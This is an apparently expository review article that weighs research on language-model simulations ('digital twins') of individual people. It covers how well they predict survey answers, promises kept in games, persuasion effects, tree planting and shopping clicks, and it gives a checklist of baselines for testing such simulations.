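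The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the question-specific signal. Earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific signal, and would have recovered more if they had been free of noise.

"Stable" here means only that an answer lasted about a month. A man who says that family comes first because his parents always said so may have a very stable deviation and still live quite differently. A real change of mind during that month counts as noise. The 61.2% is therefore a limit on predicting survey answers, and we can't infer from it how much of anyone's lived values the survey measured.

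### Policy opinions are the easy case

The one-tenth figure is an average over very different questions. Participants in Twin-2K-500 rated their own support for ten policies, estimated how much of the public supported each one, and answered 29 other items from the experiments on judgment. Ahn and colleagues analysed these groups of questions separately. Each number in the table is a percentage of the variance in deviations within that group.

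| Questions | Stable question-specific signal | Recovered by the twins | Recovered by earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimated public support for the same policies | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| The other 29 items | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The twins recovered roughly a quarter of the available signal about people's own policy views, but under 1% on the other 29 items. People answered both sets of questions fairly consistently, so the difference doesn't come from one set being mostly noise. The middle row is more surprising, because the same model, given the same information about the same people, had some success predicting which policies a person supports but very little predicting which policies that person thinks are popular. This comparison is rough because the two sets of answers used different scales.

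A likely explanation is that policy views go together with party and ideology, and the model receives both. The ANES results fit this: GPT-3's predictions explained about 21% of the differences between people in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 0.05% in patriotism. A builder who validates a simulation on political opinions is therefore testing it on questions where a few facts about a person help a lot in predicting the answer. Party probably matters much less to whether a father would take a pay cut for shorter hours.

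Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the twins failed because the records lacked the information or because the model didn't use it. Their reference method suggests both. They trained a ridge regression, a fairly simple statistical model, to predict deviations using the same records, and tested it on people left out of the training. It explained 15.4% of the variance in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the twins did. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the target question. Still, the records must have contained more usable information than the language model extracted. But 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable 61.2%, so much of what distinguishes people on these questions may not be in the records, or not in a form that a regression can use.

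In the 19 studies, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made its predictions vary more between people but capture less of how those people actually differed. The variation rose from 63% to 93% of that in real answers, while the question-specific signal the model recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in the experiments it had trained on and 0.7% in new ones. Builders who quote results for a fine-tuned model should say whether they tested it on experiments it had trained on or on new ones.

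### Nineteen new studies of the same people

The 19 studies come from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The team, which includes Toubia, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back to answer questions about new material, and 1,784 people took part. The team registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each person with three different levels of information, and random guessing served as a fourth condition.

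| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, guessing at random | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None, using the language model | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Peng and colleagues computed each correlation across people, separately for each outcome, so knowing the item mean doesn't raise the correlation. A correlation of 0.20 would correspond to placing about 56% of people in the correct half of the sample, by the conversion used earlier for attitudes and behaviour.

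Simulations from the full record, which includes hundreds of answers, were only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than simulations from 14 demographic facts, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the correlation between predicted and actual answers was about a third higher. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen with an example in which two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulations from demographics predict 3 for both, while simulations from the full record predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one, so accuracy is the same, but only the full-record predictions show which person feels less in control. On a real outcome of this kind, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 89% to 91%.

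The correlation is therefore the more useful score for choosing between people, but it isn't enough for acting on one person's behalf. If a simulation ranks the father correctly among other fathers but overstates by half how much pay he would give up for a free Friday, it could accept a job with a pay cut he would have refused.

Peng and colleagues also found that the full-record twins resembled other simulations more than they resembled the real people. On average, a twin's answers differed by 25% of the scale from the real person's, by 18% from those of a model with no information about the person, and by 13% from those of a model with only the person's demographics. The long questionnaire had changed the simulation's answers less than one would hope.

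They found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others, which seems to contradict the pattern for policy opinions. But the studies asked different things. Supporting a policy is closely related to the party and ideology already in the record, while deciding whether to share a particular article is less closely related. If this explains the difference, a simulation's accuracy depends on how closely the record is related to the question, and "politics" is too broad a category to predict it. Correlations were also lower where people had reason to give a socially desirable answer, which is a concern for questions about family, work and money.

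### Could simulated answers save any interviews?

A researcher who wants only a population average may not care whether each individual prediction is right, but he may still hope that simulations will let him interview fewer people. To test whether they can, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, define statistical substitutability as the extent to which a simulation's predictions reduce the human measurement needed for a valid estimate of a particular human quantity.

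The method they use starts with a group of people who answer for real and whose answers the model also predicts. The model then makes predictions for many more people who don't answer. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average prediction for the people not asked + average of (real answer − predicted answer) for the people asked.

The second term corrects the model's average error. If twins overstate support for vaccines, for example, researchers can use the real answers to estimate by how much. The correction can't show which of the remaining people differ from the average. When researchers weight the predictions optimally and have an unlimited supply of them, the variance of the estimate falls by at most a fraction *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between real and predicted answers. Researchers can leave out a tenth of the human sample without losing precision only if *ρ*² exceeds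 0.10, which requires a correlation above about 0.32.

In an experiment that compares two groups, the correlation has to hold within each group. Otherwise it can come partly from predicting the treatment's effect, which is again a fact about the question. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 such comparisons from Twin-2K-500 and found a median correlation of 0.028. With a correlation that low, even unlimited predictions would reduce the number of participants needed by less than one in a thousand. The highest correlation was 0.26, still below 0.32. They also drew 500 repeated samples for each comparison, keeping 90% of the people in each group, and the twins' predictions never made up for the missing 10%.

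A simulation can reproduce an average effect and still fail this test, as one comparison, on framing, shows. People choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses rather than gains. This effect was 0.76 standard deviations among the participants and 0.94 among their twins, which most researchers would consider a decent replication. But the correlation between participants and their twins within the groups was 0.003, so the twins' answers gave practically no information about which participants leaned one way or the other.

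Wang and colleagues suspected that these tasks had too little to do with anything in the records, so they tried a more favourable one: predicting how negatively Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where a person's party is plainly relevant. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22, and the largest reduction in variance for any model was 6.9%. That is an improvement, but it would save only about seven interviews in a hundred, even if the researcher already knew how much weight to give the predictions.

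These discouraging results are less independent than they look. The studies by Toubia, Peng, Ahn, Wang and their colleagues all rely heavily on the same panel of Americans and the same long questionnaire, and several of the analyses reuse the same predictions. They examine a few simulations in different ways, so they can't establish that every simulation fails in this way.

### Why the Stanford simulations look better

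The newest results from Park and colleagues, whose interviews and prompts the first section described, suggest the opposite. The researchers also report a baseline that ignores the person. They count exact matches on questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), so the appropriate baseline is the most common answer to each question.

| | Random guessing | Same prediction for everyone | Simulation | Participants' retest |
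|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500, 17 tasks | 59.2% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 81.6% |
| GSS, 150 items | 35% | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% |

The two simulations are almost equally accurate. But the one built from interviews and surveys covers two-thirds of the distance from its baseline to the retest, while the Twin-2K-500 simulation falls below its baseline. Park and colleagues also repeated Peng's comparison with a generic model, for 200 participants. Simulations built from demographics matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Adding the interview and survey answers changed these figures to 64% and 73%.

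Richer information can't be the whole explanation, because Peng's twins were also based on hundreds of answers. The studies differ in their measures, models and questions.

The measure accounts for some of the contrast. Partial credit gives high scores to predictions in the middle of the scale. In the invented example, predicting the item mean was 87% accurate with partial credit but matched only one answer in nine exactly. This leaves only six percentage points between the baseline and the retest in Twin-2K-500, compared with 20 on the GSS, for a simulation to show that it has captured something about individuals. But the choice of measure doesn't explain why one simulation comfortably beats its baseline and the other doesn't reach it. On GSS items with ordered answers, Park and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.64 between simulated and real answers, against 0.76 for the retest.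 They used a type of correlation that estimates agreement between underlying opinions and usually comes out higher than the ordinary type, but hardly by enough to explain the gap between 0.20 and 0.64.

The model matters too. Park and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than GPT-4.1. When simulating the same people from the same interviews, Claude Opus 5.5 was off by 0.51 points on the personality trait of openness, on a five-point scale, and the older GPT-4o was off by 0.62. Claude Opus 5.5 also predicted GSS answers as well as a statistical model trained on other participants' answers (72.8% against 72.6%), whereas the Twin-2K-500 twins extracted far less information than the ridge regression. However, newer models have not always helped. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 in the 19 studies, and in Wang's political test the newer version had a higher correlation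 in only two of three model families.

Differences in the questions probably explain most of the disagreement. When Ahn compared policy opinions with other items, using the same people, records and model, the signal recovered differed more than thirtyfold. GSS items resemble the policy opinions because many ask about attitudes and the model is given the person's answers to the rest of the survey. Park and colleagues describe this as predicting like from like. In the interviews, people also state or imply their answers to a good share of the items. Peng's participants, by contrast, reacted to articles, job advertisements and products that their records didn't mention.

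If this is right, both sets of results are correct about what they tested. A current model with a rich record can tell people apart on familiar survey questions, but it is much less certain that it can do so on unfamiliar ones. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on the 19 studies would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the use of older models.

### Checking a reported score

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that apply simulated answers and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six reported an item-mean baseline, so readers will often have to ask for more than the published score. Most of the checks below need only a file that lists the person, question, real answer and prediction for each response.

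1. Find out the scoring rule, and apply it to random guesses and to one fixed answer per question. The fixed answer should be the average for partial credit and the most common answer for exact matches, calculated from the other participants. Then work out how far the simulation gets from that baseline towards the retest. An item that nearly everyone finds easy to agree with, like those in Kaiser's difficulty formula, will add almost nothing here.

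2. Run the same model with no information about the person, and again with demographics only. If the two-hour interview barely improves on age, sex and party, the builder should know this before paying for a thousand more.

3. Subtract the item mean from the real and simulated answers, and correlate them across people for each question. A correlation across one person's answers won't do, because the item mean alone can make it high.

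4. Give each person's predictions to somebody else and score them again. Whatever accuracy survives the swap has nothing to do with having the right person.

5. Ask some participants the same questions twice. Without a retest, nobody can tell whether a low correlation comes from a poor simulation or from people who answer differently every time.

6. Look separately at people far from the average. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four older models, including GPT-4, fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users, based on their posts. The models did better for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, they often stayed close to the middle or did well at one end and badly at the other. Reading the posts did not consistently improve on answering without them.

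7. Check whether the model can answer in character at all. Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models a person's true trait scores in place of the posts. A model that still answers wrongly has trouble turning a description into answers, and collecting more material about the person is unlikely to fix that.

8. Sort the questions by how much the person's record gives away, and report each group separately. The group that resembles the intended use should decide whether the simulation is good enough. If it is going to advise the father about jobs, its success at predicting his views on deportation is not much of a recommendation.

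## Testing predictions against what people then did

The scores in the last section all compare one answer with another. To test whether a simulation predicts behaviour, a researcher needs a record of what the person did that doesn't rely on the person's own account. Few simulation studies have such a record, but those that do suggest that the behaviour language models predict matches what people say more closely than their actual behaviour does. Even a very good forecaster's predictions would show some of this pattern.

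### Climate beliefs and planted trees

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) uses an international experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Participants answered four questions about their belief in climate change and nine about their support for climate policies, all on scales from 0 to 100. They could also choose to do the Work for Environmental Protection Task, which earned up to eight planted trees for picking out numbers on a screen. This required a small but real sacrifice, a few minutes of boredom. Li and Ji converted the number of trees to the same 0–100 scale.

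Three language models received a short profile of each participant, covering age, gender, country, education, household appliances, social position, political orientation and the person's estimate of how many climate scientists think humans are causing climate change. In separate runs, the models predicted the person's beliefs, policy support and number of trees. On average, their predictions were off by about 15 to 18 points for belief and policy support, and by 41 to 43 points for trees. The error for trees is very large, since predicting four trees for everyone could never be off by more than 50 points.

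The models' limitations don't fully explain the poor predictions. Li and Ji also trained ordinary regressions on other participants' results, using the same kinds of information, and these predicted all three outcomes about as well as the models did. The profiles probably contain little that separates people who plant trees from people who don't.

The models did go wrong in how they connected belief with action. Among the real participants, the correlation between the two was only 0.11. Li and Ji give these figures for one of the models, GPT-4o-mini:

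| Source of the data | Correlation between belief and tree planting |
|---|---|
| Real participants | 0.11 |
| Simulation from the profile | 0.39 |
| Simulation from the profile and the results of six similar people | 0.49 |
| Simulation that first infers the person's values and norms | 0.75 |

The last prompt follows a psychological theory in which values lead to beliefs, beliefs to a sense of obligation, and obligation to action. A model that derives both the belief and the number of trees from the same inferred values will make the two agree.

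Li and Ji tried two instructions meant to weaken the link the model drew between attitudes and behaviour. The original researchers had randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of 11 interventions, such as writing a letter to future generations, so Li and Ji could measure the model's error as the difference between an intervention's predicted and real effects. When they told the model to infer attitudes and behaviour independently, its error for tree planting rose by 2.3 to 3.4 points for all three interventions they tested. When they instead told it that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes, the error fell by 2.1 points for a message about scientific consensus and hardly changed for one about social norms, but it rose by 8 points for an exercise about one's future self.

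These results suggest that adding a similar reminder to a prompt, saying that people often don't do what they say, won't help much, because the model still has to predict which people won't, and when. Li and Ji found another sign of the same difficulty when they rewrote the interventions to argue the opposite case. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but those on tree planting followed no consistent pattern.

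All three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) are small and, as of late 2026, old. The profiles gave them much less information than a two-hour interview would. A current model with a richer record might do considerably better, so the 0.39 and 0.75 results shouldn't be generalized to all language models.

### Why good guesses agree with each other

Even an excellent forecaster would produce some of the exaggeration. Suppose a single score, based on a person's profile, accounts for 10% of the differences between people in both climate belief and tree planting, and nothing else connects the two. Among real people, belief and planting then correlate at √0.10 × √0.10, or 0.10. A forecaster who knows only the score must base both predictions on it, so the predictions correlate perfectly with each other. They leave out everything the profile doesn't cover, such as a crying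 baby or a liking for number puzzles, which weakens the correlation between belief and action among real people.

Li and Ji set the models' randomness to zero, so each simulated answer was close to a single best guess. The high correlations would mislead anyone who used the simulated data to study how belief relates to action, but the individual guesses could still have been good. The prompt with the highest correlation, 0.75, also gave the most accurate intervention effects, with an average error of 5.4 to 5.8 points, depending on the model, compared with 8.7 to 9.4 for the plain profile.

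The same caution applies to *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026), a study of false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. It used two American surveys and one South Korean survey, with 1,571 participants in all. Participants rated how accurate each claim was and how willing they would be to share it. The models received each participant's demographics, attitudes and media habits, and facts about the people they talked to.

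| Correlation between belief and willingness to share | Health | Climate | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Simulations | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Willingness to share is also self-reported, and nobody observed whether the participants shared anything. The study therefore shows that simulations overstate the correlation between two stated answers, which is only indirect evidence about behaviour. Choi and colleagues also averaged the answers of all their models for each person before calculating these correlations. Averaging removes random variation that real participants' answers still contain, so the simulations look more extreme in this comparison than any single model would.

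Another of their findings is harder to explain in this way. In the human data, a statistical model predicted belief and sharing noticeably worse without information about people's social contacts. In the simulated data, leaving that information out made little or no difference, and the predictions depended almost entirely on attitudes and habits. If the same happens with other kinds of behaviour, a model simulating a father from the facts that he puts his family first and that everyone on his team stays until eight will probably give too much weight to the first fact and too little to the second.

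### Promises in a game

A cleaner test compares the probability a model assigns to an act with how often people then do it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Words or Deeds?* with 42 students at a Chinese university. Each student played five games of six rounds against AI agents with different assigned personalities, for a total of 1,260 rounds.

In every round, the player and the agent could talk before each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 2 points. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the other got none. If both defected, neither scored. Players therefore had a reason to promise cooperation even if they planned to defect. When players announced a decision, they kept to it about 74% of the time.

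Eight openly available models then predicted the players' choices in the last four games. The measure was how often they assigned a higher probability of cooperation to a round in which a player cooperated than to one in which a player defected. They did so 80% of the time with only the record of earlier decisions, 70% with only the conversations, and 79% with both. Adding the conversations to the record did not detectably improve the predictions.

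The conversation affected the predictions in ways that overall accuracy does not show. The table covers the 646 rounds in which the player announced a decision. Its last row shows the score a forecaster would get by believing every announcement.

| Prediction based on | All 646 rounds | 470 kept | 176 broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier decisions in the same game | 73% | 76% | 65% |
| The same, plus the current conversation | 74% | 95% | 17% |
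| Believing every announcement | 73% | 100% | 0% |

When given the conversation, the models predicted much like the credulous forecaster. Their predictions improved for kept promises and got much worse for broken ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

Ignoring the promises would also have been a mistake. In 53 rounds, a player announced a choice he had not yet made in that game, such as cooperating when he had only defected so far. The models put the chance that he would make that choice at 13% from the earlier decisions alone, and at 69% when they also had the conversation. Players followed through 40% of the time, so the promises did help predict their choices, but much less than the models' estimates implied. This result comes from only 20 players, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%.

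Zhang and colleagues used invented announcements to confirm that the announcements themselves were changing the predictions. They added a one-sentence announcement to the conversation in rounds where the player had made none. Accuracy rose from 75% to 98% when the sentence matched what the player then did, and fell to 8% when it contradicted what he did.

They also found a remedy that worked better than Li and Ji's instructions, which was to give the models a short list of what the player had said he would do and what he did in each earlier round. In the 53 rounds above, this brought the predicted chance down from 69% to 40%, which was the observed rate. For players who had already broken a promise in the game, the predicted chance of cooperation fell from 60% to 40%, though they cooperated only 29% of the time. Supplying the earlier conversations without pairing each promise with its outcome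 lowered it only to 49%.

A builder can do the same for a real person. One line stating that a father promised to be home by six on nine Fridays and managed it on four may be more useful to a model than a year of his timesheets and an interview in which he says he is usually home by six.

The game differs from ordinary life in important ways. The stakes were low, and Zhang and colleagues had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A promise to an opponent is also a bargaining move, while survey respondents usually have less to gain by misleading anyone. But "I will cooperate this round" specifies the exact act and time, so under Ajzen and Fishbein's matching rule it should predict behaviour better than almost any survey item. Players still did not do what they had announced about a quarter of the time.

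The players' behaviour also depended on whom they were dealing with. In the games used for prediction, they cooperated in 71% of rounds with an agent that had an agreeable personality and 55% with an extraverted one. Given all the decisions and conversations, the models predicted 65% and 63%. The models' error was close to zero when averaged over all five agents, so the average alone would not have revealed these errors. Similarly, a simulation may correctly predict how a father keeps his word to his manager but be wrong about how he keeps it to his children.

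### Persuading simulated people

Simulated people also seem to change their minds too easily. *From Synthetic to Human* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared about 1,200 real people with 1,200 simulations based on those people's data and 1,200 invented characters. Each read a fixed text or talked to a chatbot that encouraged environmentally friendly behaviour. The preprint, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), describes conversations of up to five rounds that emphasised using less disposable plastic. Some chatbots appealed to moral principles, some appealed to the person's future self, and others gave practical instructions.

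The views expressed by the simulations and the invented characters shifted significantly, while those of the real people barely changed. Simulations based on real participants came closer to the human result than invented characters did, but still overestimated the effect. The published paper's title refers to behaviour change, but this finding is about stated views, so the simulations were wrong even about what people said they thought. A company or campaign that tests its messages this way will probably mistake a message with no real effect for a success.

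One possible reason is that language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) gave nine fairly small open models invented American identities and surveyed each simulated person's views on a topic and openness to persuasion. They then paired these characters for a conversation, and another model rated how much each pair agreed on a scale from 1 to 5. In the model they examined most closely, the broad pattern was sensible, with average agreement of 3.76 between characters who held the same view and 1.90 between those most opposed.

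Oddly, telling two opposed characters to take a firm stance made them agree slightly more, and among the most opposed pairs, the least open characters agreed the most. Pairs who shared a strong dislike also agreed much less than pairs who shared a strong liking (2.6 against 4.8). Mooney and colleagues compared these conversations with what theories of human discussion predict and had no human comparison group, so we can't tell how large the discrepancies are.

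In Li and Ji's data, simulated behaviour follows too closely from simulated attitudes, but in Mooney's conversations it sometimes doesn't follow from them at all. The difference in format may explain this. When a model answers each question from the same profile, the profile makes the answers consistent with each other, while in a conversation the other speaker's last remark may influence the model more than the profile does. A simulation that will negotiate for somebody therefore needs testing in negotiations, even if it has done well on questionnaires.

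### Predicting experiments on opinions and on behaviour

Predictions of whole experiments look more encouraging. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how representative samples of Americans would respond under each condition, and the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier working paper by the same team, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. But the predicted effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley.

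Participants in a survey experiment typically read something and then answer questions, so correct predictions of the results are mostly about what people will say. In a field experiment, researchers change something in people's everyday surroundings and record the result, which is often something people do. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, extracted 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals, on subjects such as job discrimination, household finance and incentives in schools. They wrote two false versions of each conclusion. If an experiment had found that housing vouchers reduce employment, for example, the false versions would be that vouchers increase employment and that they have no relationship to it. The model received a description of the experiment and had to pick the true conclusion. GPT-4o was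 right 78% of the time when it first identified which details were decisive.

A forecaster could be right about half the time by mostly ignoring the option that two things are unrelated, since economists seldom publish an experiment to report that. About 50% is therefore a better baseline than the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three options. The descriptions also included the experiment's goal, which may hint at what the researchers expected to find.

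The model might also have remembered some results from its training data. Chen and colleagues checked this with papers published in 2024, after the training data ended, and found higher accuracy on them than on papers from any earlier year. This is good evidence against simple recall, but not conclusive, because economists often circulate drafts for years before publication.

When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question 20 times, it was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Repeating a question and taking the most common answer would not expose those errors, because the model repeats them.

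They also tested only the direction of each effect, changing "job training increases income by 30%" to "job training increases income". This is a prediction about aggregate behaviour and gives little information about individuals. Suppose job training raises earnings by 0.2 standard deviations, and earnings follow a bell curve among both trained and untrained people. A randomly chosen trainee will then earn more than a randomly chosen untrained person only 56% of the time. A model can therefore predict the effect of training correctly without being able to predict which trainees will benefit.

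A correlation of 0.85 and an accuracy of 78% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show whether models predict opinions or behaviour better. Li and Ji's experiment allows a fairer comparison, since the same models predicted the effects of the same interventions on both opinions and behaviour. The models' errors were largest for tree planting, where the regressions also did worst, so some of the difficulty comes from the behaviour itself.

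When messages are tested on simulated customers, the doubling found in the survey experiments compounds the gap between intention and behaviour. If an advertisement raises simulated customers' intention to buy by one standard deviation, the increase among real customers may be only half that. By Webb and Sheeran's figures, purchases would then rise by about 0.27 standard deviations. Both corrections are averages from other settings, but a manager who ignores them could expect nearly four times the actual effect.

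### A model's own values and actions

A separate line of research tests whether language models act on the values they state. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how far they agreed with each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics (for example, health in Nigeria). In a separate task, the models chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. In the Nigerian health setting, GPT-4o-mini rejected the value of social power but chose the action that expressed it. On a scale where 1 means values and actions always match, the best model scored 0.56 and the worst 0.18.

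The work matters for deciding how far to trust a model that acts on its own behalf, but it isn't evidence about person simulation, because it involved no real people and the "actions" were choices between two written descriptions. A model's own inconsistency also doesn't help it reproduce someone else's. A father who says that family comes first but stays at work until eight is inconsistent in a particular way, on particular evenings. A model that contradicts itself about social power in Nigeria has no advantage in predicting which evenings those will be. A perfectly consistent model could simulate him well if it had learned how his behavior differs from what he says.

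### Designing the test

Suppose a builder wants to know whether his simulations of 100 fathers can predict which of them will leave work by six on Friday. On Monday, he stores each simulation's prediction and asks each father what he intends to do. All 100 say they will leave by six. On Friday, with the fathers' consent, he checks the office's door records and finds that 73 did.

The builder of a simulation should report its accuracy separately for the 73 fathers who did as they said and the 27 who didn't. A simulation that predicts that every father will do as he said is right about 73% of the fathers overall but none of the 27. If a simulation scores 75% overall, the builder can't tell whether it has learned anything about individuals without seeing the two groups' scores separately.

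On Monday, though, nobody knows who will break his word, so the builder also needs groups he can define in advance. *Words or Deeds?* suggests comparing each statement with the person's record. One group would be fathers who have left by six on most recent Fridays and say they'll do so again, and the other would be fathers who have stayed late every week but say they'll leave by six this time. The second group is more informative because the statement and the record conflict, and the simulation has to weigh one against the other. Within each group, the builder should check whether about 70% of the fathers given a 70% chance of leaving on time did so. Two simple rules provide a baseline: predict that each father will do what he said, or predict that he will do what he did last week.

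The builder could also check whether attitudes and behaviour are as strongly correlated in the simulations as in the real people, provided the attitudes vary. For example, the builder could ask the real fathers how important they think it is to be home in the evening, correlate their answers with their leaving times, and then do the same for the simulations. The human correlation should come from the same people, questions and acts, because a published correlation may reflect a question that matched the behaviour more closely or a longer record of behaviour.

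The sample also has to be large enough. With 50 people, a measured correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.38, so the builder could hardly tell it from the 0.39 in Li and Ji's simulations. With 400 people, the range narrows to between 0.01 and 0.21.

To avoid penalising a simulation for giving its best guess, the builder can have it produce several varied answers for each father and calculate the correlation using one answer per father at a time. The builder can also compare the simulation's best guesses with those of a regression that uses the same information. If the regression's guesses are just as strongly correlated, the correlation comes from the information, not the language model.

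A simulation can have realistic coupling and a correct total and still be wrong about which people do what. If it predicts that 27 fathers will stay late but picks them at random, it will be right about only 61% of the fathers on average (0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27), which is worse than believing everyone. A builder who wants only the total can correct the simulation with a sample of real people, as Hullman and colleagues recommend, but the sample has to record when they left, because correcting with their survey answers would only bring the simulation closer to what fathers say.

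A father who said he would leave and then stayed late may still have meant what he said. A colleague may have been ill, or a client may have called at ten to six, and the door records would look the same as if he had never intended to leave. The builder should ask the fathers who stayed what happened, and observe each father on several Fridays so that the simulation of him isn't judged on one unusual afternoon.

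## Inferring values from records of what a person did

If people's statements are a poor guide to their behaviour, a builder can instead give the model only a record of what the person did. For the father who says that family comes first, this might include three years of door times, calendar entries and bank payments. An interviewer's wording can't affect these records. In the promise game, models predicted players' choices better from their earlier decisions than from their conversations.

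Behavioural records do help to predict behaviour, but getting from a record to the person's values takes something more.

### Choices in psychology experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned psychology experiments into text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the participants' choices. This is one of the largest efforts to train a model on behaviour. The resulting model, Centaur, reads the instructions and one participant's choices so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

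Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a 64% chance, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also predicted better than Llama on logic problems, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data.

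Predicting a person's next choice is easier than producing a whole series of choices, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) show in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In one of their tasks, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds these rates swap. A player might use the first machine for 55 rounds, notice the change, and use the second for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice would get 98 of the 99 predictions right. But if the same rule generated the choices, starting with the first machine, it would choose that machine in all 100 rounds.

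Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In another slot-machine task, Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not improve over the rounds as people's do, whereas Binz and colleagues had reported that it earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Both findings can be true, because Centaur could earn a similar total through a different sequence of choices.

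*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) is more favourable. It reports that Centaur's simulations were useful for discovering theories in a task close to its training data, where each choice was independent of the last and participants got no feedback. It recommends using human participants for tasks further from that data. By contrast, whether a father stays late at work tonight depends partly on how late he stayed yesterday, and his family gives him plenty of feedback. An agent that managed his calendar for a year would also be increasingly working from its own earlier decisions, so testing its next-day predictions wouldn't be enough.

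Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind and calls it a move towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". This objection matters for inferring the father's values, though it may not matter for forecasting behavior.

### Predicting a shopper's next click

Shopping records are closer to ordinary life and involve real money. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used 31,865 Amazon sessions. A model reads the pages a shopper has seen and what he did on each, then predicts his next action. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches exactly, including any words typed into the search box. The best model without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.9% of the time. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B went from 4.3% to 17.3% after fine-tuning on shopping sessions.

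The standard is strict, since nobody could reliably predict which of forty similar products a shopper will click or how he will misspell a search. The pattern of errors is more informative. About 86% of the sessions ended without a purchase, but models without fine-tuning tended to keep shopping or buy something when the real shopper closed the window. Lu and colleagues suspect this comes from training models to complete tasks. If so, a simulated father may finish the report simply because of that training.

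*OPERA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 51 Amazon customers for four weeks, collecting 692 sessions. The customers also completed a survey about their personality and shopping habits, and could choose to be interviewed. Of the four models tested without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did best. It predicted 21.5% of next actions with the customer's profile and 22.1% without it, so the profile didn't help. The other three models scored between 8% and 16%.

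In *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team later trained Qwen2.5-7B on these data, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when its prediction matched the shopper's action.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Next action exactly right |
|---|---|
| Before training | 7.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 35.1% |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 39.6% |
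| The same training, without a profile | 37.8% |
| The same training, with another shopper's profile | 28.9% |

Most of the improvement came from learning how people shop, and the right profile added less than two percentage points. The profile mattered more for predicting whether a session would end in a purchase. Without it, that score fell from 79 to 60 out of 100. The wrong profile made predictions considerably worse, so the trained model was clearly using the profiles. But the test covered only 15 shoppers. If some of their other sessions were in the training data, the profile may have helped partly by identifying a shopper whose usual behavior the model had already learned.

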